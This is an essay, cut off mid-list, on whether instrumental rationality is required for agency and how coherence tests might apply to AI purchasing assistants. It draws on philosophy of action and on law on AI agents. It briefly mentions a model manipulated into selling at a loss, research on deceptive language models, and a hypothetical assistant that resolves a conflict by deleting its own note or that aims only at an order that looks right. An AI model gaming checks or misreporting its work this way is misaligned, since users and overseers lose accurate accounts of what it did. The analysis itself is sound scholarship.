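# Instrumental Rationality as a Test of Agency in AI Systems

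## What the question asks and the terms it uses

To be instrumentally rational is to fit means to ends, by taking, or being disposed to take, the steps one believes one's ends require. Almost every philosopher counts this as an important part of practical reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports that some go further and suggest that a tendency towards it is part of what makes something an intention, a desire or an action. On that view, an agent (something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to or through) must be able to fit means to ends at least some of the time. Companies now sell "AI agents", software that shops, books travel and writes code with little supervision. Whether any of this software acts in the philosophers' sense is disputed. One way to approach the dispute is to test whether a system's choices and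 steps fit together as they would if it had ends and pursued them.

### An order for the wrong parts

Suppose a repair workshop tells a purchasing assistant, a program that runs on a language model, to buy twelve replacement seals for a leaking pump for no more than £600. The assistant searches several suppliers' sites, compares prices and orders twelve seals for £540, but they fit a different pump. The seller doesn't accept returns, so the workshop has spent £540 without fixing the leak.

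The case is invented but ordinary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes technology providers adding purchase features to their AI products and signing up established retailers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) collects real mishaps, including a journalist's AI assistant that spent $31 on a dozen eggs and an office shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run, where people persuaded Claude to sell goods at a loss.

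A clerk who ordered the wrong seals would have acted, even if carelessly, while a vending machine that drops the wrong can has only malfunctioned. What would make the assistant's order an action like the clerk's, rather than a malfunction?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Two stock cases from the philosophy of action show that the outcome alone doesn't determine whether someone acted. In the first, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The person didn't plan to alert the burglar, but doing so still counts as their action because they turned on the light intentionally. In the second, which comes from Donald Davidson, a climber intends to loosen his grip on a rope to get rid of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens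 by itself, so he gets what he intended without performing an action.

So whether the order was an action or a mere malfunction depends on what led to it, not on whether it lost or saved money. The bare facts about the seals are consistent with several explanations. The assistant may have misread the catalogue, mistaken an outdated part number for the current one, and ordered what would have fixed the pump had the number been right. It may have submitted the right number, only for the supplier's web form to drop a digit. Or it may have written in its own notes that only one seal fits this pump, and then ordered a different one anyway.

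### Ends, means and coherence

Distinguishing these accounts requires a few definitions that use words like "believe" and "intend". Whether such words apply to a program is disputed. On Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view, they apply whenever they help to predict behaviour. Realists hold that they apply only if the program has inner states with the right contents. The definitions work on either view.

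An end is what a system is trying to bring about, which in this example is twelve seals that fit, for at most £600. In everyday speech, "means" are tools or money, but philosophers more often use the word for the actions, choices and intentions that put them to use. A means may cause the end, as placing an order causes a delivery, or only meet a precondition for it, as opening an account with the supplier does.

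Means-end coherence is the consistency condition that links the two. A system violates it at a time *t* if three things hold together at *t*:

1. it intends an end E;
2. it believes that it will achieve E only if it intends a means M;
3. it does not intend M.

The exact wording matters because looser versions would count coherent agents as incoherent. The words "only if" require the agent to believe that the means is necessary. A traveller who intends to reach Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can coherently refuse to fly, since she may plan to go by sea. Likewise, an assistant can coherently pass over one supplier when another has the same seals. The belief must also be about *intending* the means. A dentist knows that pulling a tooth will hurt, but needs to intend only the use of the instruments, not the pain. Finally, the intention must be necessary now. A new doctoral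 student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork. Under these conditions, opportunities for instrumental incoherence may be very rare, as the philosopher Joseph Raz noted. This makes testing for it difficult, because the tester has to find or build a situation in which only one route to the end remains open, the system has recognized this, and the step is due.

Coherence also requires much less than success or good sense. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin, is coherent. So is a madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button. The assistant that misread the catalogue was coherent in the same way as the petrol drinker, because it acted in line with a false belief. The assistant was also coherent when the web form dropped a digit, and ordering the wrong part was not something it did. Only the assistant that ordered against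 its own note was incoherent, and only if it still had the end when it placed the order.

Even that assistant might be an agent. A capacity is something a system can do in suitable conditions, and a system can have one without exercising it on a given occasion. A sleeping clerk exercises very little agency but is still an agent. A tired clerk who knows which form to send and fails to send it is incoherent because the clerk has ends and beliefs that ought to fit together. A single lapse therefore doesn't remove the capacity, and a single good purchase doesn't establish it, since the purchase might have been luck. Chai and Railton (2025) draw the same distinction in *Agency in Humans and AI*, using "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. They also treat the capability as a matter of degree, along seven dimensions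 that include representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning. On their account, a robotic vacuum cleaner rates low on these dimensions, but not at zero on all of them.

Coherence is local when it holds within a limited scope, such as one means-end link, task or conversation, and global when it holds across all of a system's choices, tasks and conversations. Suppose a smoker wants health above all but, out of habit, lights a cigarette in order to smoke it. The smoker is locally coherent, because lighting the cigarette is a means to smoking it, but not globally coherent, because smoking harms health.

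### How a language model places an order

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four tokens to every three words.) Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives a toy example. After the words "long explanations of AI are", a model might give these probabilities:

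| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| dull | 0.4 |
| fascinating | 0.3 |
| irrelevant | 0.3 |

The system then picks a word. Under greedy selection it picks the most likely one, so the answer is "dull" every time. Under sampling it draws at random according to the probabilities, so "dull" comes up four times in ten. Chatbots generally sample, usually after discarding the least likely words. The system adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model's context is the text it receives in one session, including its own earlier replies.

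In the seals example, suppose that when the assistant writes out the part number, the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. With the same model and the same instruction, greedy selection never produces the wrong order, while sampling produces it one time in five. It is not obvious whether such an error is more like a clerk's slip of the pen or like the web form that dropped a digit, and a tester who looks at a single run cannot tell a slip from a settled disposition.

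The probabilities come from training. Developers first show the model vast amounts of text, compare each of its predictions with the word that followed, and adjust the network's internal weights slightly towards the right answer. Most then train it further by reward. They score its outputs, often by what human users prefer, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. After this second stage, the probabilities reflect what earned reward as well as how a text would be likely to continue.

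A model by itself only returns text, so to buy anything it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and repeated turns. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) likewise describes a language agent as a language model inside a larger architecture that makes long-term planning possible. In the workshop's case, the scaffold puts the instruction and a list of available tools in the model's context. The model outputs a search command, and the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs an order, which the scaffold sends with the workshop's payment details. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, gives a similar example in which an AI agent breaks "book a holiday" into choosing a place, finding a room and arranging travel within a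 limited budget. The plan may be stored in a file of notes that the model rereads at each turn rather than in the model's weights, which makes it harder to say exactly what is being judged.

### Agent, legal agent, legal person

In computing, "agent" is a technical term, and a system needs little to qualify. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent as one that selects whatever action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. Philosophers tend to require more, but they disagree about how much. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium that brought the two fields together. There, Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency, which is goal-directed and adaptive; intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency, which adds reflection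 on those states. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense.

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, which Desai and Riedl set beside the textbook definition, the principal agrees that the agent will have power to affect the principal's legal relations while acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A legal person, by contrast, is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name.

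A clerk who buys seals for the workshop is an agent, a legal person and a legal agent. The same clerk buying their own lunch is an agent and a legal person, but not a legal agent. A dog that digs up a flower bed acts, on most views, but is not a legal person. A company is a legal person whether or not companies act. The purchasing assistant is not a legal person in England and Wales, where the Law Commission mentions legal personality for AI systems only as a "potentially radical option" for reform. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person, so however well the assistant plans, it is not a legal agent on that wording either, but neither point bears on whether it acts.

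The mix-up has practical effects. Desai and Riedl quote a call to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense" and to treat software agents like human ones. They reply that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that agency law is more useful as a list of harms to avoid than as rules to apply directly to such software.

The law also separates attribution from liability. Attribution is treating an output or act as some party's own, for instance as its promise. Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost or penalty for a harm. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade law commission UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, has a rule for attribution but not for liability. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under this rule,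 the order for the wrong seals is the workshop's order. The official guide to the Model Law leaves it to other rules to determine who bears the £540 loss. The guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". It uses "action" for any operation that a party may want to rely on, and avoids "decision" because that word might suggest a will. A lawyer can therefore refer to the assistant's "action" without taking a side in the philosophical dispute.

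Liability can also depend on factors unrelated to agency. TechSpot reports that the US retailer Target's terms require customers to pay even when an AI shopping assistant orders the wrong items. Coyle writes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (2026) that such errors will still count as failures of performance in many UK consumer disputes. However, practice has not settled, and a source in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) calls liability for unintended purchases "wide open".

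### Necessity and evidence

The thesis that coherence tests bear on agency has two parts. The necessity claim is that a system is an agent (*A*) only if it has local means-end rationality (*R*), at least sometimes and in some part of its activity. In symbols, this is *A* → *R*. The evidence claim is that a coherence test can show that a given system has this rationality. Passing the test (*T*) supports *R* to the extent that P(*T* | *R*) is greater than P(*T* | not-*R*).

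Either can hold without the other. Suppose that agency does require means-end rationality, but that Hattiangadi is right that language models only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Human writing contains many examples of people working out what to buy and how, so a model might produce a flawless plan for getting the seals without fitting any means to any end. P(*T* | not-*R*) would be high, and a pass would be weak evidence of means-end rationality. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related concern about experiments on deception by language models. If an experimenter supplies the objective in the prompt, that objective can fully explain the behaviour, even if the model has no objective of its own. The paper reports no existing experiment that avoids this problem. The workshop's instruction is also an objective in the prompt, but whether an agent's ends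 must be its own is a separate question from whether it pursues them coherently.

Suppose instead that the tests work but necessity is false. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count even bacteria as agents, because bacteria keep themselves going by regulating their exchange with their surroundings, without representing any goal. If that is agency and it falls short of means-end rationality, then something can act without fitting means to ends. A good test could still show that the purchasing assistant does fit means to ends. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that necessity is false, pointing out that philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds.

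If both claims are true, a pass supports *R*, but *R* is only necessary for *A*, so a pass removes one ground for denying that the assistant is an agent and leaves any others in place. A failure would rule out *A* if it showed that the assistant lacks *R*. But someone can have a capacity and still fail a test of it, as the tired clerk does, so a negative verdict needs some reason to think that the failure is more than a lapse. Goldstein offers such a reason, arguing that the way language models choose their words guarantees incoherent choices and may leave the models below the level of coherence that beliefs and desires require. The incoherence arises mainly between separate prompts, though, and Goldstein allows that a single continuous conversation may avoid it. The purchasing assistant does its buying in one session, so the argument counts against its agency only if agency requires more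 than local coherence.

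## Does agency require instrumental rationality?

Philosophers who answer yes do not all mean the same thing. On some versions of the claim a single botched errand would refute it, while others leave room for a lifetime of botched errands. It helps to separate four theses, from the strongest down to outright denial:

- *Every action*: everything an agent does is instrumentally rational.
- *Most actions*: most of what an agent does is instrumentally rational, though it sometimes lapses.
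- *Capacity*: an agent must be able to fit means to ends and must do so somewhere in its activity, however often it fails elsewhere.
- *No condition*: something can be an agent without this capacity.

The capacity thesis is the same claim as *A* → *R*. It follows from the most-actions thesis (barring extraordinary luck), which follows from the every-action thesis, so a clear case of an agent without the capacity would refute all three. A clear case of an irrational action would refute only the every-action thesis.

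Here, a single action is "instrumentally rational" if the agent does it because it seems to serve one of their ends, and in doing it doesn't skip a step they believe that end requires. A smoker who lights up from habit meets this local standard but fails the global one.

### Reading ends off behaviour

One argument that agency requires instrumental rationality, made by Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, starts from a problem about evidence. Suppose a stranger watches the workshop's assistant order a seal that doesn't fit the pump. The assistant may want a working pump and believe that the seal fits. Or it may want to waste the workshop's money and believe that the seal doesn't fit. Any single action is consistent with countless pairs of an end and a belief, because an observer can pick an odd end and then a belief to match. So the observer has to work out the assistant's ends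 and beliefs together.

Lewis (1974) gives the problem its purest form. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, including his history and how he would behave if things were different. From this alone the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two principles guide the work. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter credits Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place. Under the rationalization principle, those beliefs and desires must make sense of what Karl does, so that he comes out as choosing, among the actions open to him, the one with the highest expected utility:

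EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is how likely Karl thinks state *s* is, and U(*a*, *s*) is how much he wants the outcome of doing *a* in that state. U represents his ends and P represents his beliefs, and the interpreter solves for both at once.

The argument about agency then runs as follows:

1. Something acts, in the philosophers' sense, only if it does things because of what it wants and believes.
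2. It wants and believes things only if an interpreter with all the evidence could correctly ascribe those wants and beliefs to it.
3. The interpreter can ascribe them only by finding ends and beliefs that make sense of most of its behaviour.
4. So something acts only if most of its behaviour makes sense as a way of serving its ends, given its beliefs.

The argument needs the word "most" because it has to allow for mistakes. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson (2004) distinguishes the irrational from the merely nonrational by calling it "a failure within the house of reason". A falling stone is nonrational. A clerk who puts one order in the wrong tray has made a mistake, which an observer can recognize because all the other orders show what the clerk was trying to do. If orders landed in trays at random, nothing would show that the clerk was trying to file them, and there would be no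 mistake to find. The argument therefore does not support the every-action thesis.

Whether the argument establishes the most-actions thesis depends on what "behaviour" covers. If it covers only what Karl in fact does, then someone drugged for most of their life might not qualify as an agent. But Lewis's evidence also includes what Karl *would* do, and a person can have orderly dispositions even if their actual behaviour is disorderly. On that reading, the argument supports only the capacity thesis, and strictly only part of it, since a person might be disposed to fit means to ends without ever having had occasion to do so.

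Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that any behaviour trivially confirms Lewis's two principles. A stone rolling downhill "wants" to be lower and "believes" that rolling will get it there. If desires and beliefs can be ascribed that easily, step 3 excludes nothing and everything is an agent. Charity partly answers the objection, because we would not want to be lower if we were in the stone's place. Dennett's version answers it better. On his account, to take the intentional stance towards a chess program is to ignore its circuits, suppose that it wants to win and knows the position, and predict the move that would serve that end. The program has those ends and beliefs to the extent that the predictions are reliable and hard to get in other ways. We can already predict the stone's motion from gravity, so ascribing a desire to it adds no predictions.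 Piper's objection also applies to testing, since a tester who chooses the ends after seeing the behaviour can find some that fit any run of purchases. The tester therefore has to fix the ends beforehand.

Even careful interpreters may disagree about what the assistant wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this tradition as denying that there is one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes. The assistant may want seals that fit, or it may want to finish with an order that looks right, and its purchases are consistent with both. That leaves its end open but doesn't much threaten the capacity thesis, because on either reading the assistant fits means to an end.

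Step 2 is the most open to objection. A realist about mental states can accept that interpreters discover ends by looking for sensible behaviour, but deny that having ends consists in behaving sensibly. Suppose a patient's mind is intact, but damaged nerves turn every intention into a random movement. Nobody watching could tell what the patient wants, yet the patient presumably wants things. If that is right, the argument supports the evidence claim from the previous section better than it supports necessity. However, the patient still has the capacity for instrumental rationality, since they go on intending means to their ends. A counterexample to necessity would have to be someone who has ends but never intends any means to them.

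### What it takes to will an end

Christine Korsgaard argues that no such person could exist. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she asks why practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends, which most philosophers had treated as too obvious to explain. She argues that rationalists can't explain how this requirement could motivate anyone, and that empiricists can't explain how it could guide anyone. She bases her own answer on what it is to have an end.

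The starting point is the difference between wanting and willing. Someone can want a BMW, refuse to do the kind of work that would pay for one, and be perfectly coherent. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, likewise observes that nothing requires us to take the necessary means to things we merely happen to desire. If the same person *wills* to own a BMW and still refuses to take the only job that would pay for it, something has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Korsgaard's explanation, which in steps is roughly this:

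1. To will an end, as opposed to wanting it, is to commit oneself to bringing it about.
2. One brings an end about by taking the means to it.
3. So anyone who wills an end has already committed themselves to taking the means.
4. So anyone who wills the end and omits a means they know to be necessary breaks a commitment of their own, not a rule from outside.

A state counts as willing because it involves the commitment, whether or not the person keeps it. People often fail to keep it, so these four steps don't imply that all, or even most, actions are instrumentally rational.

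Korsgaard has a further argument in the same paper that bears more directly on agency. Suppose that timidity, idleness or depression derailed someone every time they set out to do something. Each desire would control them in turn, and their will would be no different from whichever desire was in control. In Korsgaard's words, "my will is never active", and the person does not exist as an agent. Critics, including Niko Kolodny, reply that this gives nobody a reason to be coherent on a given occasion, because one lapse doesn't endanger anyone's agency. That seems right as an objection to Korsgaard's larger project, since she wanted to explain why incoherence is a fault every time it occurs. But making it concedes the point that matters here. If total failure would abolish the agent and occasional failure would not, the capacity thesis is true and the two stronger theses don't follow.

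The argument has two limits, the first of which concerns what willing an end involves. Korsgaard holds that to will an end, one must see something good in it and think there is a reason to pursue it. Wallace has pointed out that people pursue ends in which they see no good, as an addict may, and can do so coherently or incoherently. So the capacity to fit means to ends seems not to depend on endorsing the ends. This matters for the workshop's assistant, which might track an end reliably without anything that looks like endorsement.

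Korsgaard also thinks the instrumental requirement can't stand alone, because there is no requirement to take the means unless there are also ends that one is required to have. If she is right, the capacity thesis is true but describes only part of what agency requires. Her later work makes a moral principle, Kant's categorical imperative, constitutive of agency too. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects that people with evil ends often plan with great care and seem thoroughly unified agents. This objection counts against the moral addition but not against the instrumental requirement, since careful planners of evil acts meet that requirement.

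### A requirement nobody could break

The best-known difficulty for constitutive arguments is about error. In *The Error Condition*, Fix introduces it by contrasting two sorts of principle. If fruit fell faster than a formula for gravity allows, the formula would be false. If someone drives on the left on Route 66, they break American traffic law, but the law is still in force. A principle guides action only if people can violate it. If complying with the instrumental principle is part of what makes something an action, then anything that fails to comply isn't an action. No action can then violate the principle, so it requires nothing of anyone.

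This is close to decisive against the every-action thesis, at least if its defender also wants the instrumental principle to be a standard people should meet. The defender could keep the thesis by giving up the standard. Some philosophers argue that instrumental incoherence is impossible, because anyone who really willed the end would will the means. On this view, the assistant that noted the right seal and then ordered another no longer had the end of fixing the pump. But then every agent would pass a coherence test, because each apparent failure would just reveal a different end.

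A better reply is that having the capacity for instrumental rationality is part of what it is to be an agent, but exercising it on every occasion is not. One possible worry comes from Douglas Lavin, whose paper Fix discusses. He argues that if being an agent includes both the power to follow the instrumental principle and the power to violate it, then nothing about agency favours following it. Fix answers that violating a principle is not a second power. Only something that can walk can trip, but tripping is not a further skill. It is something that can happen to a person while walking, and we understand it as a way for walking to go wrong. Gilbert Ryle similarly called spelling a competence and misspelling a liability that comes with it. Korsgaard's own examples of failure fit this pattern, since they feature people who are inert from depression or paralysed by terror.

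Fix also uses a case from J. L. Austin that the every-action thesis can't account for. A sergeant orders "Right turn" and a soldier turns left. The soldier was paying attention and knows left from right, so no false belief explains the turn. The soldier simply made a mistake in acting, and the left turn was still something the soldier did.

Fix reserves capacities for organisms, which would settle the question about software. Everything else has only "vulnerabilities", such as a body's liability to explode in a blast, which can't be exercised well or badly. But the reply to the error objection relies on there being a standard by which the exercise of the capacity can go well or badly, not on the restriction to organisms, and people do judge purchasing assistants by how well they buy. Whether such a standard belongs to the assistant or only to those who built it and use it is a separate dispute.

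A puzzle of Lewis Carroll's gives another reason to locate the requirement in a capacity. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Adding the premise "if those premises are true, the conclusion is true" doesn't help, because the tortoise accepts that too and still infers nothing. Peter Railton and James Dreier constructed a practical version, in which someone has ends but never applies means-end reasoning to them. Giving this person the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires doesn't help, because they won't apply means-end reasoning to that end either. Likewise, writing "always take the steps your goals require" into the assistant's instructions is useless unless the assistant can already get from an instruction to a step. The ability to fit means to ends therefore can't consist in having one more end, and anything that acts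 on an end must have this ability in some other form.

### Narrow and wide scope

The definition of means-end coherence specifies which combination of attitudes is incoherent, and there are two ways to turn it into a requirement. I(*E*) and I(*M*) stand for intending the end and intending the means, B stands for the belief that the first intention will succeed only with the second, and O[…] stands for "rationality requires that …".

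- Narrow scope: if I(*E*) and B, then O[I(*M*)].
- Wide scope: O[if I(*E*) and B, then I(*M*)].

The two readings differ only in where the O stands, but this changes what rationality requires. Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, the ruler has created a duty to murder merely by setting himself a goal. The wide reading avoids this because it requires only that he not hold the end and the belief without also intending to kill. He can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

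Wide scope also has difficulties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* collects. Suppose the ruler can change neither his intention nor his belief. He can then comply only by intending the murder, and if one ought to take the necessary means to whatever one ought to do, he again has a duty to murder. Michael Bratman responds that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, so people who can't revise their ends don't have that reason. This response has trouble with people who deliberate carefully without knowing that they couldn't have revised an end.

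The symmetry objection is more general. Under a wide-scope requirement, an agent can escape incoherence by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief that the means is necessary. All three satisfy the formula equally well, but they don't seem equally rational. Ceasing to believe that a step is necessary simply because it is unwelcome looks like wishful thinking, and giving up the end looks more like making the requirement inapplicable than like meeting it. In the workshop's case, an assistant that has written "only part 4471 fits" and is about to order something else could become coherent by ordering part 4471 or by deleting the note. A test that checked only for coherence would score both the same, which is a reason for testers to record how a system resolved a conflict as well as whether it did.

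But the choice between narrow and wide scope does not affect whether agents need the capacity. On both readings, an agent violates the requirement in exactly the same state, when I(*E*) and B hold and I(*M*) does not. The readings differ on what the agent should do next.

### Denying the norm without denying the capacity

Some philosophers go further and deny that there is any distinct requirement to be instrumentally coherent. Joseph Raz, who called instrumental rationality a myth, holds that reasons for an end are also reasons for plans that would help to achieve it, and that there is no further reason to be coherent for its own sake. On his view, someone with a fixed intention to kill their boss has no reason to do it efficiently. Raz treats incoherence only as a sign that a person's rational capacities are working badly, much as blurred vision is a sign of a problem with the eyes.

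Kolodny traces the apparent force of the norm to other reasons. One proposal is that whenever someone is incoherent, some attitude is already at fault: they shouldn't have the end, or shouldn't hold the belief, or should intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem with the example of a shopper who needs one can of beans and can choose between two equally good ones. No reason forbids or demands the intention to take the left one. Yet if the shopper intends to take it and believes they must reach for it, but doesn't intend to reach, they are incoherent, although it is hard to find an attitude that is independently wrong. Kolodny's other proposal, the transparency account, explains the force of the norm from the person's own point of view. When we tell people that they are incoherent, we point out what they already believe they have reason to do, and they feel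 moved by that belief, which may be false. A problem case for this account is a woman who knows that she should give up her plan to kill her boss but instead comes to intend to poison the coffee, as the plan requires. She goes against her own judgement about her reasons and still seems to have become more coherent in one respect.

If Raz and Kolodny are entirely right, people have no special duty to be coherent, but agency may still require the ability to fit means to ends. Raz's comparison with eyesight suggests that it does, since only a creature that can see can have blurred vision. On Kolodny's account, anything that responds to its beliefs about reasons for ends and for means will normally be coherent. The ability to fit means to ends would then be a by-product of something more basic, but it would be no less necessary for agency.

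David Enoch's "shmagency" objection sounds more threatening. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, explains it by comparison with chess. Someone who moves the pieces without caring about the rules or the aim of chess isn't playing it, but may reasonably ask why they should. Similarly, a "shmagent" is very like an agent but lacks the commitments that are supposed to make something an agent. If the constitutive norms bind only agents, why should anyone be an agent rather than a shmagent?

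Defenders of the constitutive approach usually reply that anyone who asks the question, or tries to give up being an agent, is already exercising agency and so already has the commitments. Others reply that agency is valuable and worth keeping. Leffler answers the first reply by imagining a sophisticated shmagent that was never an agent and so has no agency to escape. The norms never applied to it, and the fact that we can't escape agency doesn't make them apply.

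Enoch's objection and Leffler's extension of it concern whether the norms of agency have authority over everything that might ask about them. Both rely on the premise that a thing without the constitutive commitments isn't an agent, because otherwise there would be no contrast between agents and shmagents. So they don't undermine the capacity thesis, though they do cast doubt on its importance. A company could build software that searches, compares, orders and pays but falls just short of whatever commitments agency involves. The software wouldn't be an agent, but someone could fairly ask why that should matter to anybody dealing with it.

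### Weak wills, compulsions and a scratched photograph

The two stronger theses face counterexamples from ordinary human behaviour. In a case of weakness of will, someone intends to finish a tax return tonight and believes they will do so only if they start now, but puts on another film. Watching the film is an action, and a rational one by the local standard, because they wanted to see it and pressed the right buttons. It fails the global standard. If they still intend to finish the return, they are also means-end incoherent while they watch. If they have instead dropped that intention but still believe they ought to finish, the incoherence is between what they judge best and what they intend, which the instrumental requirement does not cover. John Broome gives a more drastic example of irrational action, in which a hotel guest who wants to live, and knows that the window is the only way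 out of a fire, sits on the sill singing until the flames arrive.

Compulsion is a harder case for the global standard, which requires agents to be rational most of the time. A person may spend most of each day washing their hands, know that their hands are clean, and hate every minute. Most of what this person does is irrational, yet it would be bizarre to deny that they are an agent. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, concludes that intentional agents must have capacities for flexible behaviour but needn't always exercise them. She contrasts people with the *Sphex* wasp. In the often-repeated story, the wasp drags its prey to the burrow and goes inside to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the prey a little in the meantime, the wasp drags it back and checks again, over and over. The hand-washer's routine can look just as rigid, but they would find another tap if someone locked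 the bathroom, and in the rest of their life they book appointments and cook dinner. On these examples, the person differs from the wasp in being able to adapt when something gets in the way, however often they repeat a pointless routine.

A different kind of case, made famous by Rosalind Hursthouse, challenges the local standard itself. A woman in a fit of hatred scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her rival. She does it intentionally but not for any reason, and she wouldn't have done it if the emotion hadn't gripped her. Hursthouse called actions that meet these three conditions "arational", and her other examples include jumping for joy and tearing one's clothes in grief. We usually explain an action by naming an end and a belief that the action would serve it. Such a belief is hard to find here, since the woman doesn't think that the scratches will hurt her rival. Saying that she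 wants to express her hatred and believes that scratching will express it seems to describe what she is doing, not something she is doing it *for*.

A defender of the every-action thesis might answer that the woman's end is just to scratch out the eyes, and that she believes she is doing so. This saves the thesis by treating every intentional action as its own end, but the thesis then means little more than that intentional actions are intentional. Without this reply the every-action thesis fails, and the example of the soldier who turned left had already put it in doubt. The most-actions thesis is probably true of most people by the local standard. But a *requirement* on agency would have to hold for every possible agent, including one who spends a long period of mourning wailing and tearing things. The most-actions thesis would also need a way of counting actions, and it isn't clear whether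 writing an email is one action or fifty.

None of this counts against the capacity thesis, and the photograph case even gives it some support. The woman picks up something sharp and aims for the eyes, and if the photograph slips she holds it down. O'Brien, who cites the case as one of acting purposefully without a purpose in mind, suggests that purposeful behaviour typically follows a course, so that some events would disrupt it and others are proper parts of it. Someone who whistles while working has no purpose beyond the whistling, but whistles each phrase for the sake of the tune. Philosophers count such parts as means too, since playing one bar of a sonata helps to bring about the sonata by being part of it. So an action that serves no further end can still contain small means-end links. A single leap for joy may contain none, but Hursthouse's examples don't show that a creature capable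 *only* of such leaps would be an agent.

### Could an agent do without ends?

The remaining possibility is the no-condition thesis. Its best defence, in Millgram's *Bounded Agency* (2019), relies on the idea that the mark of an agent is determination, the ability to stay on course despite obstacles, rather than on examples of irrational people. A person walking to a parked car allows for the wind and steps round children to get there, whereas a ball kicked towards the car may or may not arrive. Millgram argues that the agent needn't be committed to an end, which sets a finish line from which one reasons back to the steps. A politician committed to serving constituents, for example, has no finish line and survives by regularly exchanging one goal for another.

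For Millgram, pursuing ends is therefore one design for an agent among several. It fails when the ends lose their point, as they did for the courtier whose only ambition was rank, once a revolution had abolished the nobility. A second design uses plans and policies, and it fails where life is too chaotic for planning. A third uses feedback, so the agent does more of whatever is going well and less of whatever is going badly. He also mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which carry out instructions within fixed prohibitions, as a design that theories of rationality have ignored.

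These examples show that means-end reasoning need not govern an agent's life overall, but they less clearly show an agent that does no such reasoning. The walker who steps round the children is fitting a means to an end. The politician drops goals often but presumably pursues each one while it lasts, and Millgram's feedback-driven agent uses its feedback to select new goals. A true exception would have to be a simpler version of the feedback-driven agent that only drifts towards what is better and away from what is worse, much as bacteria do. Philosophers of simple organisms disagree about whether that still counts as agency.

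Millgram also has a bolder argument, which Walden (2018) reports in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*. "Action" may be like "game", a word for things that resemble one another in various ways without sharing any one feature, which would explain why each proposed definition has run into exceptions. Walden doesn't find this track record persuasive on its own, because if agents really are so varied, we can infer little about the next definition from the failure of past ones. Millgram's stronger argument is an analogy with software. People invented structured programming, and it would be silly to argue about which style of programming is metaphysically necessary. If ways of organising action are also inventions, then it is a mistake to ask what every agent must have, and engineers may yet invent a kind of agent that no existing theory fits. Walden suggests that agency resembles art in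 that what counts as agency is always open to dispute.

The analogy doesn't produce an agent that lacks the capacity, but it helps show a condition on which the earlier arguments depend. Walden describes a common charge that constitutive arguments begin with agency in the broadest sense, which nobody can escape, and then derive their conclusions from a special kind of agency, which is optional. The interpretation argument assumes in its first step that an agent does things because of what it wants and believes, and Korsgaard's assumes that an agent wills ends. Given those assumptions, the capacity thesis is hard to resist, because it is difficult to make sense of an end on which its owner could never act. Neither argument applies to something said to act without wanting, believing or willing. A purchasing assistant that turned out to have no means-end capacity could therefore still be an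 agent in some thinner sense, but those who call it an agent could not also say that it ordered the seals *in order to* mend the pump.

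## How much coherence to require, and over what span

The capacity thesis requires an agent to fit means to ends somewhere in its activity, which could mean in a single step or over a year's work. Anyone who applies the thesis to the workshop's purchasing assistant has to decide how long a period to examine and how many lapses to allow within it.

### Four readings of "local"

Local coherence can refer to at least four kinds of stretch, and the assistant would have to do something different to pass on each.

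- *One means-end link.* The assistant intends to get seals that fit, believes that only part 4471 fits, and the time to order has come. It passes if it intends to order part 4471, or if it no longer has the end or the belief.
- *One task.* All the steps of the purchase have to fit together. An assistant that picks the right part and then pays for a courier that takes the total over £600 fails, although the courier did get the seals there sooner.
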